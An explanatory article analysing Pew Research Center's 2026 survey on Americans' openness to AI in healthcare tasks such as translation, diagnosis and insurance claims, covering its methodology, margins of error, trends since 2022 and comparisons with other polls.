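# Pew's 2026 survey on AI in medical and insurance decisions

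## How the survey was done and what it asked

In June 2026, few US adults told Pew Research Center that they would let AI diagnose patients or decide health insurance claims on its own. 46% wanted it to have no part in claims decisions. Most were open to AI in more routine healthcare work, such as translating for a patient or scheduling appointments, though the largest group wanted a person to review the result.

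Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan American research organization that polls the public and takes no position on policy. Its parent and main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew ran the survey from 22 to 28 June 2026 and published the results on 29 October in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026). The local New York site Fingerlakes1.com covered it the same day in *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). Pew's title describes Americans as open to AI in healthcare, but CBS News headlined its story on the same numbers *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*. Which description fits better depends a good deal on who answered and what Pew asked them.

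### Who answered

The respondents all belong to the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of randomly recruited US adults who answer its surveys. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, an earlier report from the same survey, set out how people get onto it. About once a year Pew draws a random sample of households from the Postal Service's list of delivery addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Each household gets a letter and a small payment in advance. The letter asks for the adult with the next birthday, a rule that keeps the household's keenest survey-taker from stepping forward every time. That adult fills in a recruitment survey, and Pew then invites people who completed it to join the panel. (Members who joined before 2018 came in through random telephone calls instead.)

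Pew sampled 4,069 panel members for the June survey, and 3,488 of them completed it, a response rate of 86%. Of the other 581 people, 413 never logged on or picked up the phone, 118 made contact but answered nothing, and 48 gave up partway. Pew removed the remaining two for careless answering, which it checks for by looking for people who leave many questions blank or always pick the first or last option. According to Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, the survey firm SSRS did the fieldwork in English and Spanish, with 3,362 people answering online and 126 speaking to a live interviewer by telephone. Participants could claim between $5 and $20, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach.

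The 86% flatters the survey somewhat, since it counts only people who were already on the panel. Pew also publishes a cumulative response rate, which goes back to the first letter, and that rate is 3%. It is the product of four steps:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 ≈ 0.03

Of every 1,000 people Pew tried to recruit, about 120 (12%) answered the recruitment survey, and 89 of those (74%) agreed to join the panel. About 36 of the 89 (40%) were still active by June 2026, and 31 of those (86%) completed this survey.

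The results can still be accurate with a response rate that low, provided the 969 people who dropped out along the way think about AI in medicine much as the 31 do. They will be biased if the dropouts think differently and Pew has no means of correcting for it. For example, people who are content to fill in web questionnaires year after year may be more comfortable with computers than people who threw the letter away, in which case the survey would overstate openness to AI. The response rate doesn't show whether this happened or by how much.

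Pew corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Each panel member starts with a weight based on their chance of being recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights until the panel matches the population on a list of characteristics, adjusts again for the chance of selection into this particular survey, and repeats the matching on the people who completed it. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights, at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so that no respondent counts for too much.

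The characteristics used for weighting include age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, years lived in the United States, religion, party, volunteering, and turnout and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They also include frequency of internet use, which partly addresses the concern about people who like computers. None of them covers health, trust in doctors or dealings with insurers. If people who have fought with an insurer are more (or less) likely to stay on the panel, the weights will correct for that only to the extent that those people also differ in the characteristics that are included.

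Pew oversampled non-Hispanic Asian adults, selecting every one on its panel, so that it would have enough respondents to report on them separately. The 540 Asian respondents make up about 15% of the sample, but Pew weights the national figures to bring them back down to their true share of the population. Kikuchi and colleagues caution that these respondents may not represent Asian adults as a whole, because most are English speakers.

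The survey also leaves out people who live in institutions, including nursing homes. This matters more here than in most polls because nursing home residents use a great deal of medical care.

### How precise the percentages are

Even a perfectly run survey of 3,488 people will miss the true national figure by a little, simply because of who happened to land in the sample. The margin of sampling error puts a size on this. Pew gives it as plus or minus 1.8 percentage points at the 95% level: if Pew repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95 results in 100 would fall within 1.8 points of what the whole population would have answered. The usual formula is

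margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) × √d

Here p is the share of people who gave a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 is used because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. The design effect, d, adjusts for the unequal weights, because a sample in which some answers count more than others gives less information than an equally weighted sample of the same size.

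Pollsters normally set p to 0.5, where the margin is widest. With 3,488 respondents and no penalty (d = 1), the formula gives 1.66 points. Pew's margin of 1.8 points implies a d of about 1.18, so the survey is about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 2,960 people. The margin is smaller for very small or very large percentages, such as about 0.8 points for a result of 5%.

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a subgroup a quarter the size of the full sample has about twice the margin. The table compares the margins the formula gives without any penalty with those Kikuchi and colleagues published.

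| Group | Respondents | Formula with d = 1 | Pew's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 3,488 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| White | 1,920 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Hispanic | 501 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Black | 349 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Asian | 540 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 569 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Ages 65 and over | 756 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Lower income | 939 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Upper income | 726 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Pew has 540 Asian respondents and 349 Black respondents, yet the two groups have the same margin of error because of the design effect. Among Asian respondents it is close to 2, so their 540 answers give about as much precision as roughly 280 equally weighted ones. The oversample improved precision, but by less than it would have if all the answers were equally weighted.

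The margin of error on a difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Asian and White adults, that is √(5.9² + 2.3²), or about 6.3 points, and a smaller gap between them could easily be chance. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), issued with a July release from the same survey, gives margins of 2.7 points for men and 2.6 for women, so a four-point gap between them is more than chance would usually produce.

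These margins of error account only for chance in who was sampled. Pew Research Center warns that question wording can also introduce error or bias, and no formula gives a margin for that.

### What Pew asked

In the main question, Pew asked how open people were to AI doing each of eight healthcare tasks. Yam and colleagues report three positions on each task: AI could do it with "a human final review", AI could do it "totally on its own", or AI should have no part in it. Pew counts people who took either of the first two positions as open to AI. Some people took none of the three positions, including about a tenth on translation.

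The difference between the first two positions is central to the dispute about AI in healthcare. Under human review, a person checks the AI's output and makes the final decision, while with AI alone, the output takes effect without a person checking it first. For example, if an AI system marks a shadow on a chest scan as a likely tumor, human review means that a radiologist looks at the scan and the mark and decides what goes into the patient's record. With AI alone, the finding goes straight into the record. Pew's wording doesn't specify who the human is or how closely they look. A doctor who studies the scan for ten minutes and one who clicks "approve" after five seconds have both, in some sense, done a final review, but respondents who chose that answer were probably picturing the first.

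The report names seven of the tasks: translating for patients, scheduling, refilling prescriptions, analyzing medical scans, explaining lab results, making diagnoses and deciding insurance claims. The eighth is almost certainly taking notes during an appointment. The survey's questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), includes that task in a related question about whether patients should be told when AI is used in their care. Pew describes the tasks in that question concretely, for example "analyze medical scans, such as X-rays or MRI images".

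Pew asked the related question of a random half of the sample, 1,737 people according to the accompanying tables of answers, also titled Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Halving the sample widens the margin of error from 1.8 points to about 2.5. It is safer to assume the same wider margin for the eight-task question, which covers the same subject. The wider margin makes no difference to the large gaps between tasks, but it could matter for a gap of three or four points.

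The insurance task involves coverage decisions, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care. A claim is a request for payment, usually made after the patient has had the care. For some treatments, the insurer also requires prior authorization, an approval that the doctor or patient must obtain before the treatment is given. A denial is a refusal to pay for care or to authorize it, and an appeal is a formal request from the patient or doctor that the insurer reconsider a denial.

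Pew's report refers to claims and does not mention prior authorization. A denied claim may leave a patient with the bill for treatment already received, while a denied prior authorization may mean the patient never gets the treatment. California Insider's *Americans with health insurance still worry about paying for care* reports a 2025 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, in which about 13% had been denied prior authorization, another 8% had had a claim denied, and about 1% had experienced both. Only about half of those with a denial appealed. Many of Pew's respondents probably had both kinds of decision in mind when they read "claims", but the survey cannot confirm this.

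A separate question asked about the respondent's own doctor rather than healthcare in general. Pasquini (2026), in *Appendix*, words it as how people would feel "if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments", and the possible answers were comfortable, uncomfortable and not sure. The question doesn't mention review, so "used" could describe a doctor who asks an AI system for a second opinion or one who passes on whatever the system produces. The Fingerlakes1.com article describes the provider as "relying" on AI, which is closer to the second case. The question also combines diagnosis and treatment, so people who would accept AI in one but not the other can't say so.

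In the remaining questions, Pew asked people to predict AI's effects. One was whether using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments would lead to better health for patients, worse health, or not much difference. Of all respondents, 99% gave one of those three answers, so Pew seems not to have offered a "not sure" option. The other questions were about AI's effect on the relationship between patients and doctors, the security of patients' health information, and access to care. People could say AI would make each of these better or worse, and Yam and colleagues found that large shares were unsure.

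That small difference in design affects how the results compare. When Pew offers "not sure" as an option, it counts that as an answer, and the "no answer" category holds only people who skipped the question online or refused it on the telephone. When Pew doesn't offer it, people with no opinion have to skip the question or choose another answer, and "not much difference" is the obvious choice. Some of the people who appear to expect AI to change little about patients' health may not know what to expect.

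## What Americans answered

### The eight tasks

Of the eight tasks, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims. For translation, 26% would let AI work alone, 52% would accept it with human review, and 12% did not want it used at all. For claims, 5% would let AI decide alone and 46% did not want it used at all.

The other six tasks fall between those two, and Yam and colleagues describe them mostly in words rather than figures. "Solid majorities" were open to AI scheduling appointments. "About half or more" would accept AI analyzing scans and explaining lab results under human review. As with claims, few people wanted AI to make diagnoses alone.

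Translation had the largest share of people open to AI in any form, at 78%, so no other task can be higher. Yam and colleagues found that 59% of lower-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills. People with higher incomes were more open, so the national figure for refills should lie between 59% and 78%.

The full split on claims takes a little arithmetic. The share open to AI having some role in claims was 40% among White adults, 45% among Hispanic adults, 39% among Black adults and 65% among Asian adults. These can be averaged using each group's approximate share of the adult population, leaving out the 3% or so who belong to none of the four:

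(0.60 × 40 + 0.18 × 45 + 0.12 × 39 + 0.07 × 65) / 0.97 ≈ 43

About 43% of adults were open to AI playing some role: 5% would let it decide alone, and about 38% would allow it with human review. About 11% must have taken none of the three positions. Rounding could move these estimates by a point or two.

| Task | AI alone | Human review | Open to AI in total | No part for AI | Not sure or no answer |
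|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for patients | 26% | 52% | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Scheduling appointments | under 39% | more than AI alone | solid majority, up to 78% | – | – |
| Refilling prescriptions | – | – | 59% to 78% | – | – |
| Taking notes | – | – | 43% to 78% | – | – |
| Explaining lab results | – | about half or more | up to 78% | – | – |
| Analyzing medical scans | – | about half or more | up to 78% | – | – |
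| Making diagnoses | low, as for claims | – | 43% to 78% | – | – |
| Deciding insurance claims | 5% | about 38% | about 43% | 46% | about 11% |

Most adults were open to AI for translation, scheduling and refills. Most were probably also open to it for scans and lab results, because "half or more" would accept AI with review and others would let it do these tasks alone.

Neither side had a majority on the use of AI in insurance claims. The largest group, 46%, wanted AI to have no part. They led those who favored human review by about eight points, which is more than chance would usually produce, even if only half the sample answered this question. But more than four in ten were open to some role for AI, and the 46% led that combined group by only about three points, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

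The majorities against AI working alone are much clearer. About 84% wanted either human review or no AI at all for claims, as did 64% for translation, where AI had its widest support. Fewer than 39% can have wanted AI to schedule appointments without a person checking, because more people chose human review than AI alone and the two shares together can't exceed 78%.

Yam and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to what is at stake. They say people accept AI in office work but become more reluctant as its output gets closer to a medical or insurance decision. That fits most of the list, but it doesn't fully explain why claims came last. On stakes alone, one would expect diagnoses to have the least support, because a wrong diagnosis can kill a patient, while a wrongly denied claim usually costs money (though it can also keep someone from getting treatment).

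Trust in whoever runs the AI might account for some of this. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies would handle AI in healthcare, and the same was true of AI companies and the government. Respondents trusted doctors more, with 26% having high confidence in them, 34% some, and 25% little or none. An insurer saves money when it denies a claim, while a doctor has no similar reason to want a wrong diagnosis. The person reviewing the AI's decision on a claim would also presumably work for the insurer, which may make human review less reassuring for claims than in a clinic. Pew didn't ask people for their reasons, so the survey can't show how much each explanation contributes.

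Among upper-income adults, 86% were open to AI on refills, 27 points more than among lower-income adults. Asian adults were 25 points more open to AI on claims than White adults. Both gaps are several times their margins of error, even if Pew asked only half the sample each question. The differences among White, Hispanic and Black adults on claims are at most six points and could be due to chance.

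### Comfort with one's own doctor using AI

People were more negative when Pew asked about their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable with this, 30% said they would be comfortable, and 10% weren't sure. Pasquini breaks the answers down by group.

| Group | Uncomfortable | Comfortable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60% | 30% | 10% |
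| Men | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Women | 65% | 24% | 10% |
| White | 59% | 31% | 9% |
| Hispanic | 64% | 24% | 11% |
| Black | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Asian | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 55% | 34% | 10% |
| Ages 65 and over | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Postgraduate degree | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| College graduate | 59% | 34% | 7% |

More than half of every group in the table would be uncomfortable, including the groups most open to AI elsewhere in the survey. The margin of error for Asian adults is 5.9 points, so the 54% who would be uncomfortable might not be a true majority, but they still clearly outnumber those who would be comfortable.

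Adults under 30 were the least likely age group to be comfortable, at 23%, compared with 34% of people 65 and over. An 11-point gap between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between men and women was 12 points, and it is more certain because Pew surveyed far more people of each sex than in either age group.

Income made the biggest difference. According to the Fingerlakes1.com article, 43% of upper-income adults were comfortable, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Pew's title for its chart of these results includes the phrase "slightly more comfortable", which seems to understate the gap, since the upper-income share is nearly double the lower-income share.

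Pew reports each characteristic separately, and the groups overlap. People with more education tend to earn more, and Asian adults in the United States have higher incomes and more education on average than the other racial and ethnic groups. Some of the greater comfort among Asian adults may therefore reflect income or schooling. The published percentages can't be used to check this because they don't compare Asian and White adults with similar incomes and education.

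### What people expect AI to change

When asked how using AI in things like diagnoses and treatments would affect patients' health, 37% of Americans expected better health, 36% expected worse, and 26% expected not much difference. The one-point gap between optimists and pessimists is within the survey's 1.8-point margin of error, so it doesn't show which group is larger.

Adults overall were evenly split, but answers differed widely by income. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected better health, 26% expected worse, and 19% expected little effect. Among lower-income adults, only 25% expected better health, while 41% expected worse and 32% expected little difference. The gap in optimism is 30 points, and the margin of error is about 5 points. One possible reason is that well-off people picture AI as an addition to a good doctor, while people who already struggle to see a doctor picture it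 as a replacement. This is a guess, as Pew didn't ask what people had in mind.

As with comfort, older adults were more positive than younger ones. Among adults under 30, 45% expected worse health and 31% expected better health. Among adults 65 and over, 42% expected better health, 26% expected worse and 30% expected little difference. Yam and colleagues also found more optimists than pessimists among men, Asian adults and people with more education.

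Some people thought AI would improve patients' health but were not comfortable with their own doctor using it. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected an improvement and only 43% were comfortable, so at least 12% must have expected an improvement without being comfortable. The same subtraction gives at least 8% for people 65 and over. The true shares could be much higher, since some of those who were comfortable may have expected no improvement.

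Answers to Pew's questions about other parts of healthcare varied a good deal. The Fingerlakes1.com article reports the figures for security, relationships, access and costs.

| AI's effect on | Better | Worse | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' health | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Relationship between patients and doctors | 10% | 47% | 43% |
| Security of health information | 8% | 51% | 41% |
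| Access to care | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| Costs | 19% | 26% | 55% |

People were most pessimistic about the security of their health information. More than six expected it to get worse for every one who expected it to improve. For the relationship between patients and doctors, the ratio was nearly five to one. The 51% who expected worse security are the only majority for either "better" or "worse" in the table, and given the margin of error, the true share could be slightly below half.

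Access to care was the only area where optimists clearly outnumbered pessimists. Someone could hold all of these views at once. An AI system that answers questions at midnight makes care easier to get, but the patient spends less time with a doctor and gives personal details to one more company.

Across five measures of this kind, between 22% and 32% of people were unsure, so a large share of the people in the last column had no opinion. On costs, more people gave neither answer than expected either an improvement or a worsening. Much of the public probably hasn't made up its mind.

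### Wanting to know about it, and to have a say

In August, Pew had already published other results from the same June survey. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of adults think it is extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them when they are using AI in their care. In the tables of answers (Pew Research Center, 2026), 44% chose "extremely important" and 27% "very important", which add up to 71% rather than 72% because of rounding. Another 16% thought it somewhat important, 7% not too important or not at all important, and 6% weren't sure.

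The random half of the sample that Pew asked about specific tasks wanted to hear about AI even in routine work.

| Should a provider tell you if AI is used to... | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Analyze medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
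| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

People can accept AI and still want to know when it is used, so these numbers should not be read as opposition to AI. A solid majority was open to AI scheduling appointments, and 56% wanted to be told about it, so many people must hold both views. The results by race suggest the same. In Pew Research Center's *White adults are more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to say*, 83% of Asian adults wanted to know if AI was used to make a diagnosis, even though Asian adults were the most open to AI in several of the eight tasks.

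Among White adults, 86% wanted to know about AI use in a diagnosis, about the same share as among Asian adults. The share was 72% among Hispanic adults and 64% among Black adults. Another 18% of Black adults said they didn't need to be told, and 15% weren't sure, about twice the share of White adults who were unsure. For AI use in scheduling, 46% of Black adults wanted to be told.

Education made little difference to how important people considered disclosure, though it made a clear difference to comfort. Pew Research Center found that 70% of people with a postgraduate degree and 67% of those with no more than a high school diploma rated disclosure extremely or very important. The share was slightly higher, at 75%, in each of the groups in between.

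None of these questions was about insurers. Pew asked whether "a healthcare provider or their office" should tell patients about AI, and the list of tasks left out insurance claims. So the survey shows that people want their doctor to tell them about AI, but not whether they want the same from their insurer, although elsewhere in the survey fewer people were open to AI for claims than for any other task.

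Many people also felt they had little control over whether a provider uses AI in their care. 20% said they had no say and 34% said "not too much", which Pew combines as 53% because of rounding. Another 16% thought they had some say, 17% thought they had quite a bit or a great deal, and 14% weren't sure. Among White adults, 60% felt they had little or no say, compared with 40% to 43% in the other three groups. Among all adults, 63% wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

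Only 16% of respondents knew that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure. Some of the 37% are probably mistaken, since AI is increasingly common in hospitals and doctors' offices and patients may have no way of noticing it. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 25% knew of AI in their care, compared with 11% of those with a high school diploma or less, but nearly the same share of both groups was unsure.

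Of the 607 respondents who knew that a provider had used AI in their care, 22% felt they understood its use extremely or very well, 44% somewhat well, and 32% not too well or not at all well. Since 16% of all adults knew of such use, only about 3.5% of adults both know that AI has played a part in their care and feel they understand that part well. When asked about AI in medicine, nearly everyone else has to imagine it or draw on an experience they don't understand well.

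### How the press reported it

Some news coverage described the August results imprecisely. Fierce Healthcare's headline, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, counted people who answered "not too much" as having no say, although only 20% had answered "none". The article's first sentence described the result correctly. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported that "a growing number" of Americans wanted doctors to disclose their use of AI, but Pew's tables give only the June 2026 figure for that question, so they can't show growth. Becker's Physician Leadership's headline, *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, added that they wanted this and "not just a disclosure", which is a fair summary of the 63% who wanted more say and the 72% who put great weight on being told.

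The October results were harder for reporters to summarize, because the survey gives a different impression depending on which question comes first. Pew led with the eight tasks and qualified the "open" in its title by adding that Americans want "humans making final calls". The subtitle describes them as split on patients' health and pessimistic about relationships with doctors. CBS News used "wary" in the headline of its 5 November story, which it summarized by saying that most Americans have qualms about AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.

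The survey supports both headlines. Pew's "open" is accurate for translation, scheduling and refills, and "humans making final calls" has even stronger support, since 64% rejected AI working alone in translation and roughly 84% rejected it in claims. CBS News applied "wary" only to diagnoses and insurance claims. That fits the survey, in which 46% wanted AI to have no part in claims and 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their own doctor using it for diagnosis and treatment.

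Pew and CBS News also each overstated the findings slightly. In its short online description of the report, Pew wrote that Americans are open to AI in tasks ranging "from scheduling to diagnoses", which suggests similar openness to both. According to the report itself, openness drops off when AI directly drives a diagnosis. CBS News reported that people "draw the line" at diagnoses and insurance decisions, which is too strong for insurance claims, where about as many people would allow AI as would exclude it.

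The story that differs most from the survey's numbers comes from the trade press. In *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, published by Healthcare Dive, Heath (2026) reported that patients were open to administrative uses such as scheduling and ambient scribing, in which AI listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. The headline fits the survey well, but Heath's summary also reported that respondents weren't comfortable with AI diagnosing conditions or handling claims "even with a human in the loop".

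In the survey, 46% of respondents wanted AI to have no part in insurance claims, while about 38% would accept it with human review. For diagnoses, 60% were uncomfortable with AI, but that question didn't mention human review, so it can't show how they would feel if a person checked the AI's work.

Pew's headline, if quoted in full, is the better description of what Americans answered about AI in healthcare as a whole. Their answers about diagnoses and insurance claims were closer to "wary" than "open".

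## Do the answers amount to rejection?

Few of the people Pew surveyed would let AI make a diagnosis or decide an insurance claim alone. This could mean that the public rejects AI in these decisions even with human review, or that it accepts AI if a human reviews its work. Mentioning review in a question should change many answers if acceptance depends on review, but few if people reject AI outright.

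For diagnosis and treatment, the evidence favors conditional acceptance, though support has weakened since 2022, especially among younger adults. The evidence for rejection is stronger for insurance claims and medication decisions.

### Comfort since 2022

Pew asked similar questions in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023) reported the answers of 11,004 members of the same panel. The Hill's *Majority in new poll would be uncomfortable with health care provider* gives the margin of error as 1.4 points.

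In both 2022 and 2026, 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment. The share who were comfortable fell from 39% to 30%, and 10% answered "not sure" in 2026. Pew seems to have added that option after 2022, when 99% said they were comfortable or uncomfortable and 1% skipped the question. More than 1% would almost certainly have chosen "not sure" if Pew had offered it.

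This makes the raw percentages hard to compare. The simplest correction is to leave out everyone who didn't take a side:

2022: 39 / (39 + 60) ≈ 39% comfortable

2026: 30 / (30 + 60) ≈ 33% comfortable

On this measure, comfort fell by six points rather than nine. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Discomfort rose from 61% to 67% by the same calculation, though the published figure was 60% both times.

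The correction assumes that the unsure people would have split the same way as everyone else if Pew had made them choose, which might not be true. If all of them had chosen "comfortable", the 2026 figure would have been 40%, and comfort would not have fallen. But about nine in ten of them would have had to choose that answer just to match 2022, which seems unlikely when most people with an opinion were uncomfortable.

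Pew also changed the question's wording. In 2022 it asked how people would feel if their health care provider "relied on" AI, and in 2026 it asked how they would feel if their doctor "used" it. The new wording is milder and should, if anything, have made people more comfortable, so the real fall may have been larger than six points.

Nearly all of the fall was among people under 50. The table uses Tyson and colleagues' figures for 2022 and Pasquini's for 2026.

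| Age | Comfortable, 2022 | Comfortable, 2026 | Leaving out the unsure, 2022 | Leaving out the unsure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 44% | 23% | 44% | 25% |
| 30 to 49 | 42% | 29% | 42% | 33% |
| 50 to 64 | 35% | 34% | 35% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 34% | 35% | 37% |

Adults under 30 went from the most comfortable age group to the least. Among people over 50, comfort may have risen slightly, but changes of two or three points in groups this size could easily be chance.

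The arrival of new young adults since 2022 can't explain all of the drop in comfort among people under 30. About 30% of a group that spans twelve years of age turns over in three and a half years. If the other 70% had stayed as comfortable as young adults were in 2022, about 31% of the whole group would be comfortable now even if none of the newcomers were. The actual figure is 25%, so a good number of young adults must have changed their minds.

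### Expectations about patients' health and other effects

The question about patients' health allows a cleaner comparison, because Pew seems to have offered the same three answers both times. Yam and colleagues describe opinion on this question as largely unchanged. That's about right overall, but the views of younger and older people moved in opposite directions.

| | Better health, 2022 | Better health, 2026 | Worse health, 2022 | Worse health, 2026 |
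|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 37% | 33% | 36% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 44% | 31% | 29% | 45% |
| Ages 65 and over | 34% | 42% | 33% | 26% |

In 2022, optimists led pessimists by 15 points among adults under 30, and the two were about even among people 65 and over. By 2026, pessimists led by 14 points in the younger group and optimists led by 16 in the older one. Pessimism also grew by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults, from 30% in each group.

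Young adults' answers may reflect a negative view of AI in general rather than of AI in medicine. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. If so, a promise that a doctor will check the AI's work may do little to change their answers about healthcare.

The age pattern varies between polls, however. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found only slight differences by age. Wolters Kluwer's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* reports that patients 55 and over were generally less comfortable than younger ones with several uses of AI in healthcare, most of them administrative. Wolters Kluwer sells software and reference tools to hospitals and doctors.

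Pew's other questions about the effects of AI are harder to compare across years, because many people answered "not sure" in 2026. The share who expected AI to harm the relationship between patients and doctors fell from 57% to 47%, but the share who expected an improvement also fell, from 13% to 10%. There were between four and five pessimists for every optimist in both years, so opinion probably changed very little.

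Expectations about AI's effect on the security of health information did worsen. In 2022, 37% of respondents expected AI to make security worse and 22% expected it to make security better. By 2026, the figures were 51% and 8%. Adding a "not sure" option should have reduced both shares, but the pessimistic share grew by 14 points.

### Does familiarity make people more comfortable?

In 2022, 50% of people who had heard a lot about AI were comfortable with it in their own care, compared with 28% of those who had heard nothing. This was some reason to expect acceptance to grow as people became more familiar with medical AI.

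Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, cite Pew figures showing that 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Comfort with medical AI fell anyway. The most likely explanation is that most people who had heard a lot about AI in 2022 already liked it. EMARKETER's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key* reports far more trust in healthcare AI among users than non-users, but it has the same problem. People who distrust AI are less likely to use it in the first place, so the gap can't show that using it creates trust.

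Other polls have also found declining support. SSRS surveyed 1,007 adults for the Ohio State University's medical center in January 2026. Lindell's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* reports that 42% were open to AI as part of their healthcare, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed AI could make healthcare more efficient fell from 64% to 55%, but was still larger than the share open to AI in their own care. If the 2024 sample was about the same size, the margin of error on each change is around five points, so both declines are probably real.

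This is the best evidence for the rejection reading, but neither Pew's question about comfort nor Ohio State's, as Lindell describes it, mentioned human review. Falling comfort could mean that people are less willing to accept AI, whatever the conditions. It could also mean that they still want a person to check the AI's work and have become less confident that anyone will.

### What changes when the question mentions review

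A Gallup survey of more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 primary care clinicians, published in November 2026, did mention clinician oversight. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician can review and override them.

Gallup's "can review" describes a weaker safeguard than the final human review in Pew's question about the eight tasks, because the AI's decision might stand unless a clinician happened to look at it and object. More than half of adults were still comfortable, though many probably didn't notice the difference.

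Comfort with AI is much lower in polls that leave out review. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Your doctor may already be using AI* that one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor using AI. EMARKETER cites a Sacred Heart University report in which about 25% of patients were comfortable with AI diagnosing health conditions and 13% with AI in surgical procedures. In the CBS News poll, a majority were uncomfortable with AI making medical diagnoses.

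| Poll | What the question described | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Sacred Heart University | AI diagnosing health conditions | 25% comfortable |
| Pew, June 2026 | Your doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | 30% comfortable |
| Ohio State, January 2026 | AI as part of your healthcare | 42% open |
| Gallup, November 2026 | AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | about 56% comfortable |

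The comparison between Pew and Gallup is the most informative. Gallup described AI as "making" decisions, which sounds more drastic than a doctor "using" it, and still found far more people comfortable. Gallup's mention of a clinician who can overrule the AI probably accounts for much of the difference, but the polls also differed in their samples and answer options, which may account for some of it. None of these polls tested this properly, which would require asking two random halves of one sample the same question, with the mention of review for one half and without it for the other.

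Vaidya's article opens with the claim that patients are "getting more comfortable" with AI making these decisions. One survey result can't establish that, and Pew's and Ohio State's figures suggest the opposite.

The 56% in the table is the share of patients in Yesil's *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (2026) who said they were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, while 36% of the clinicians thought their patients were. Yesil concludes that clinicians severely underestimate how ready patients are.

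Clinicians' guess of 36% for patients may be less wrong than the gap suggests. If Gallup asked clinicians about AI-driven decisions in general, but asked adults about decisions a clinician could override, part of the gap comes from the questions. A guess of 36% for AI with no mention of review would be close to Pew's 30%. Clinicians may also be more or less comfortable with AI than they think patients are, so the 36% can't on its own support the headline of Thompson (2026), *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*.

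### Where people refuse AI even as an assistant

Human review doesn't make AI acceptable to everyone, and for some tasks it may not make it acceptable to a majority. In Pew's 2026 survey, 46% rejected any role for AI in insurance claims, even though they could have chosen human review.

Medication seems to be another such task. In Pew Research Center's 2022 survey, two-thirds of adults said they would not want AI to help determine how much pain medication they got. The question described AI as helping with the decision, so a person might still have made the final decision. In the same survey, 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening.

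Skin cancer is usually more dangerous than the wrong dose of painkiller, so the stakes alone can't explain these answers. Perhaps people think machines read images well, but that judging pain requires listening to the patient. It is also easier to check whether a mole is cancerous than whether someone is in as much pain as they say.

The survey company Verasight found similar reluctance in *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a more recent survey of 1,000 adults. In it, 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Majorities also reserved for humans the tasks of giving emotional support and deciding whether a medicine is necessary. Someone who would trust "only" a human might still accept a doctor who had consulted an AI system, so that answer isn't quite the same as wanting AI to have no part.

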